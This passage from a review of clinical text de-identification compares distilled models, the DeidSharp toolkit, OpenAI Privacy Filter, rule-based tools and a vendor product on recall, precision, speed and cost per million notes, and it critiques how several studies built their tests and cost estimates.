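DeBERTa's overall recall was 0.88, compared with about 0.94 for Gemini, the model it learned from, when Gemini's figures are weighted by the number of items. DeBERTa therefore missed about twice as many items. Much of that gap comes from how the models marked where items begin and end. Counted by token, recall was about 0.96 for Gemini and 0.95 for DeBERTa. The gap was wider for patients' names, where DeBERTa missed 10% of tokens and Gemini missed 5%.

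A distilled model can also learn to miss what its teacher misses. Gemini's instructions were to ignore "sister" and "mother". They included "unique identifying characteristics" as a category to find, but the scores exclude that category and the professions marked in i2b2. SHIELD therefore does not show whether either model would detect "the headmaster of Colby School".

The small model, DeBERTa, was less accurate on text from a different source than its training data. On the i2b2 dataset, its recall was 0.79 for patients' names, 0.56 for phone numbers and 0.39 for hospitals. Posada and colleagues did not measure its speed or compare it with Presidio.

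Distillation also required a cloud model to read 13,000 real notes. A hospital that can't allow this could use an open model as the teacher. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B found 89% of patients' names on SHIELD, but it needs expensive graphics cards.

### DeidSharp

Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, describes DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit that combines all three kinds of detector. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher testing his own tool. An AI assistant wrote the software and drafted the paper under his direction. He settled the main comparisons before the final run, although he had already seen earlier results on the same notes. He also published a log that includes failed designs.

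DeidSharp's fullest version runs pattern rules, a RoBERTa tagger trained on i2b2, and Gemma 4 26B, an open language model. Gemma reads 2,000 characters at a time and lists the strings to remove. Its prompt of about 5,000 tokens includes forty invented notes with their answers. A program then searches for each string as a whole word, which avoids the partial matches of NAV's demonstration code. If an answer is cut short, the program runs Gemma again on half the text. If any detector fails, the program returns nothing. A name that Gemma miscopies can remain in the text unless another detector finds it.

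Burkin compared two versions of DeidSharp, one with all three detectors and one without the tagger, with five other open tools. Of the five, Deid and Philter are older programs built on rules and dictionaries, and the Stanford/Penn model is a tagger trained on clinical text. GLiNER and OpenAI Privacy Filter are general-purpose detectors.

A user tells GLiNER in plain words which types of entity to look for. These could in principle include job titles or relatives, but Burkin asked only for the types on HIPAA's list.

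OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026) says that the tagger labels a text in a single pass and that its categories include names, addresses, emails, phone numbers and account numbers. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time, so it can run locally, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Releases “Privacy Filter”*. OpenAI calls it "state of the art" and, in the model card, describes it as designed for processing text in bulk.

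The tests used 1,307 nursing notes from intensive care and 494 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. All the identifiers were invented. An item counted as found if a detector flagged any part of it.

| Detector | Nursing notes: precision | Nursing notes: recall | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, all three detectors | 0.543 | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
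| DeidSharp, rules and Gemma only | 0.832 | 0.965 | 0.993 | 0.940 |
| Deid, with local lists | 0.726 | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.921 |
| Stanford/Penn | 0.636 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.738 |
| Philter | 0.067 | 0.915 | 0.725 | 0.994 |
| GLiNER | 0.111 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.617 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.592 | 0.329 | 0.964 | 0.288 |

On the nursing notes, DeidSharp with all three detectors missed 10 of 889 items, compared with 24 for deid and 35 for Stanford/Penn. The difference from deid could be due to chance, and deid's developers had used these notes to build it. Deid dates from 2008 and needs no graphics card, so it is a high standard for any proposed language model to meet.

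DeidSharp's large lead over Stanford/Penn on the summaries comes mainly from how Burkin built the test. The original summaries have blanks in place of identifiers, and his program used rules based on context to classify each blank and fill it in. Where the rules couldn't classify a blank, the program inserted a first name or surname. These names make up 44% of the items, and Stanford/Penn found only 41% of them, compared with 89% for DeidSharp. Both found more than 99% of everything else. The unclassified blanks may be unusually hard, or a lone surname may look odd where the doctor had written something longer. Either way, hospitals should not expect a 20-point advantage on their own notes.

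The scoring is generous to partial matches. Philter detected at least part of 99.4% of the items in the summaries but only 83% of their characters, so parts of many identifiers would have stayed in the text.

Privacy Filter missed two-thirds of the items in the nursing notes. It did better on synthetic medical queries, finding 70%, but DeidSharp and Stanford/Penn both found more than 99%. Burkin ran Privacy Filter with default settings and does not break down its errors, so it is unclear whether the detector missed patients' names or mostly dates and hospitals. Its settings can greatly change the results. In Burkin's tests it removed only about 0.2% of the ordinary text in the clinical notes, whereas *MedDeID* reported 11.46% for an OpenAI detector, presumably the same one, on primary-care text.

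### What a second detector adds

If a program removes everything that either of two detectors finds, an item stays in the text only when both miss it. The wrong detections, however, add up:

missed by the pair = missed by both

wrong for the pair = wrong for A + wrong for B − wrong for both

Burkin's development tests on 844 items in other nursing notes show both effects. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from his recall and precision, with each item counted as one detection.

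| Detector | Precision | Recall | Items missed | Wrong detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.871 | 0.257 | 627 | 30 |
| RoBERTa tagger | 0.583 | 0.870 | 110 | 530 |
| Gemma | 0.876 | 0.956 | 37 | 110 |
| Tagger and Gemma | 0.571 | 0.987 | 11 | 630 |
| All three | 0.562 | 0.987 | 11 | 650 |
| Gemma, plus places and organisations from the tagger | 0.747 | 0.979 | 18 | 280 |

Adding the tagger to Gemma caught 26 more items but also added about 510 wrong detections, roughly 20 for each extra item caught. The pair's total of wrong detections is almost the sum of the separate totals, so the two models rarely made the same one. The tagger was useful mainly for places and organisations, and keeping only its detections of those kept most of the gain in recall and avoided more than half of the wrong detections.

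Even with a precision of 0.54, little ordinary text was lost from the nursing notes, because they contain few identifiers. The version with all three detectors removed only 0.57% of it. Whether that is acceptable depends on which words it removed, and Burkin, unlike the Alberta team, did not have clinicians review them.

He also tried asking Gemma to check detections before the program removed anything. When Gemma could reject only the tagger's detections, except places and organisations, precision rose by 12 points and the system missed only two more items. When Gemma could also reject its own detections, it threw out a quarter of the real identifiers. The second check that Ji and colleagues tried on student essays also rejected real identifiers.

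### Speed

In 2024, researchers compared the speed of several language models with that of their own system, which combined taggers, rules and dictionaries. They had built the system with notes from the Mayo Clinic and adapted it for Duke University's hospitals. It took 0.10 seconds per document, while Llama 3 8B, the fastest language model, took 0.29. The researchers concluded that language models were at least three times slower and five times more expensive. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the system, and they measured the times on 217 news articles, not clinical notes.

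At Duke, dictionaries of local clinics, staff and patients, drawn from the hospital's own records, raised recall on 15,716 notes from 0.989 to 0.996. A separate dictionary of medical terms that should not be removed raised precision from 0.971 to 0.982.

Simpler detectors are much faster. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, timed four designs on 100 synthetic CVs averaging 523 characters. Every design searched for the applicant's name, which the system already had, much as the London trust looks up patients' names.

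| Design | Median time | Time to start | Personal information found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.2 ms | 0.8 ms | 88.9% |
| Presidio, with extra rules | 37.6 ms | 5.0 s | 100% |
| Presidio for names, rules for the rest | 30.2 ms | 1.4 s | 100% |
| spaCy for names, rules for the rest | 13.5 ms | 1.7 s | 100% |

The pattern rules missed all 100 names of the applicants' referees but found everything else. A referee's name, like Mr Pell's in the hospital note, is not in the system's records and has no fixed form. In the output shown for the other designs, the referee's name has been removed but the job title "Shift Supervisor" remains.

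The perfect scores are weak evidence of performance on real documents, because the CVs share one layout and only five referees' names. Yashwant and colleagues warn against generalising from them. The timings are more useful. A typical call to a language model took 9.1 seconds, and running Presidio first would add only 0.4% to that time.

DeidSharp's language model, Gemma, is slower than any of these designs, although it was tested on different texts. On a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card, it took 0.4 seconds to process a nursing note and 7.5 seconds to process a discharge summary. A million nursing notes would therefore take less than five days, and a million summaries about 87 days. That would be acceptable for an archive, but several seconds per message would be too slow for a live chat like the one on Discord.

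### What a million notes would cost

The cost of a remote model depends on how much it reads and how much it writes:

cost = notes × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The table estimates the cost of processing a million notes of 755 tokens each, the average length of the Alberta letters, with a 300-token prompt. Each note therefore requires 1,055 input tokens. The output is another 755 tokens if the model rewrites the whole note, but perhaps 150 if it only lists the strings to remove. The first row assumes a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The other rows use published prices from earlier years.

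| Price per million tokens, input and output | Rewriting the note | Listing the strings |
|---|---|---|
| $2 and $10 (assumed) | $9,660 | $3,610 |
| $0.30 and $2.50 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025) | $2,200 | $690 |
| $30 and $60 (GPT-4, May 2024) | $76,950 | $40,650 |

Listing the strings is cheaper than rewriting the notes because the model writes less, and output costs more than input. Rewriting costs less if the model answers only "ANONYMOUS" for notes without personal information, as the Bordeaux models did. If 31% of notes contain personal information, as in Bordeaux, rewriting this way costs about $4,500 at the assumed prices.

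A long prompt can cancel the saving from listing the strings instead of rewriting the notes. With DeidSharp's 5,000-token prompt, listing them would cost about $13,000, more than rewriting the notes with the short prompt. Burkin found that the forty examples in the long prompt raised precision but not recall, so a hospital that paid for them would get fewer wrong deletions but would not catch more personal information.

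Posada and colleagues estimate that running Gemini 2.5 Flash over all of Stanford's notes, about 158 billion tokens, would cost about $694,000 even at a discounted rate. Output accounts for about $670,000 of that, because they assume the model would write 3.4 tokens for every token it read, although it only has to list what it finds. SHIELD has about one identifier per 39 tokens, so their assumption allows more than 130 output tokens for each identifier. At a more plausible 20 tokens each, the output would cost about $100,000. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of reading the prompt, which is more than twice as long as an average SHIELD note. Distillation still saves a lot of money on an archive of this size, but probably less than they suggest.

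A local model has no charge per token, but the user has to buy or rent hardware. In 2024, a cloud machine with one suitable graphics card cost $0.71 an hour. If it ran as fast as Burkin's desktop, processing a million discharge summaries would cost about $1,500. Research can take far more computing time per document. The Alberta team used about 1,350 hours of GPU time on de-identification for a few thousand documents.

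### A vendor's comparison

Kocaman, Santas and colleagues (2025) all work for John Snow Labs, which sells de-identification software. Their paper, *Can Zero-Shot Commercial API's Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text De-Identification?*, compares the accuracy and cost of the company's product with those of services from Microsoft and Amazon and of GPT-4o, which was given one worked example. The company's own experts marked the personal information in the 48 test notes, starting from suggestions made by deep-learning models.

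| System | Precision | Recall | Items missed entirely | Cost per million notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Snow Labs | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.9% | $2,418 |
| Azure | 0.91 | 0.92 | 3.8% | $13,125 |
| Amazon | 0.81 | 0.85 | 10.3% | $14,525 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 14.6% | $21,400 |

The company says its product is more than 80% cheaper than Azure and GPT-4o. Its cost estimate includes only $2,145 of the $7,000 monthly licence fee, apparently because the job would take nine and a half days. A hospital that had to pay for the whole month would spend about $7,270, which is still the lowest price in the table but only 45% below Azure's.

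The accuracy figures need an independent test. The paper states that the product surpasses human experts, but no human took part in the comparison. The prompt also made GPT-4o's task harder than necessary by asking for character positions, the weakness NAV warns about. Kocaman and colleagues have published the 48 notes, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Human checking

None of these studies reports the cost of human checking. Dorémus and colleagues say only that removing identifiers by hand is too expensive to be feasible, and the Stanford estimate leaves out the cost of marking SHIELD.

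If a person paid $30 an hour takes one minute to check each note, checking a million notes would cost $500,000. Checking just 1% of them would cost $5,000, more than the $3,610 for having a model list the strings in all of them. Human checkers can also miss personal information, as two experts did in nine Bordeaux notes where the models found it.
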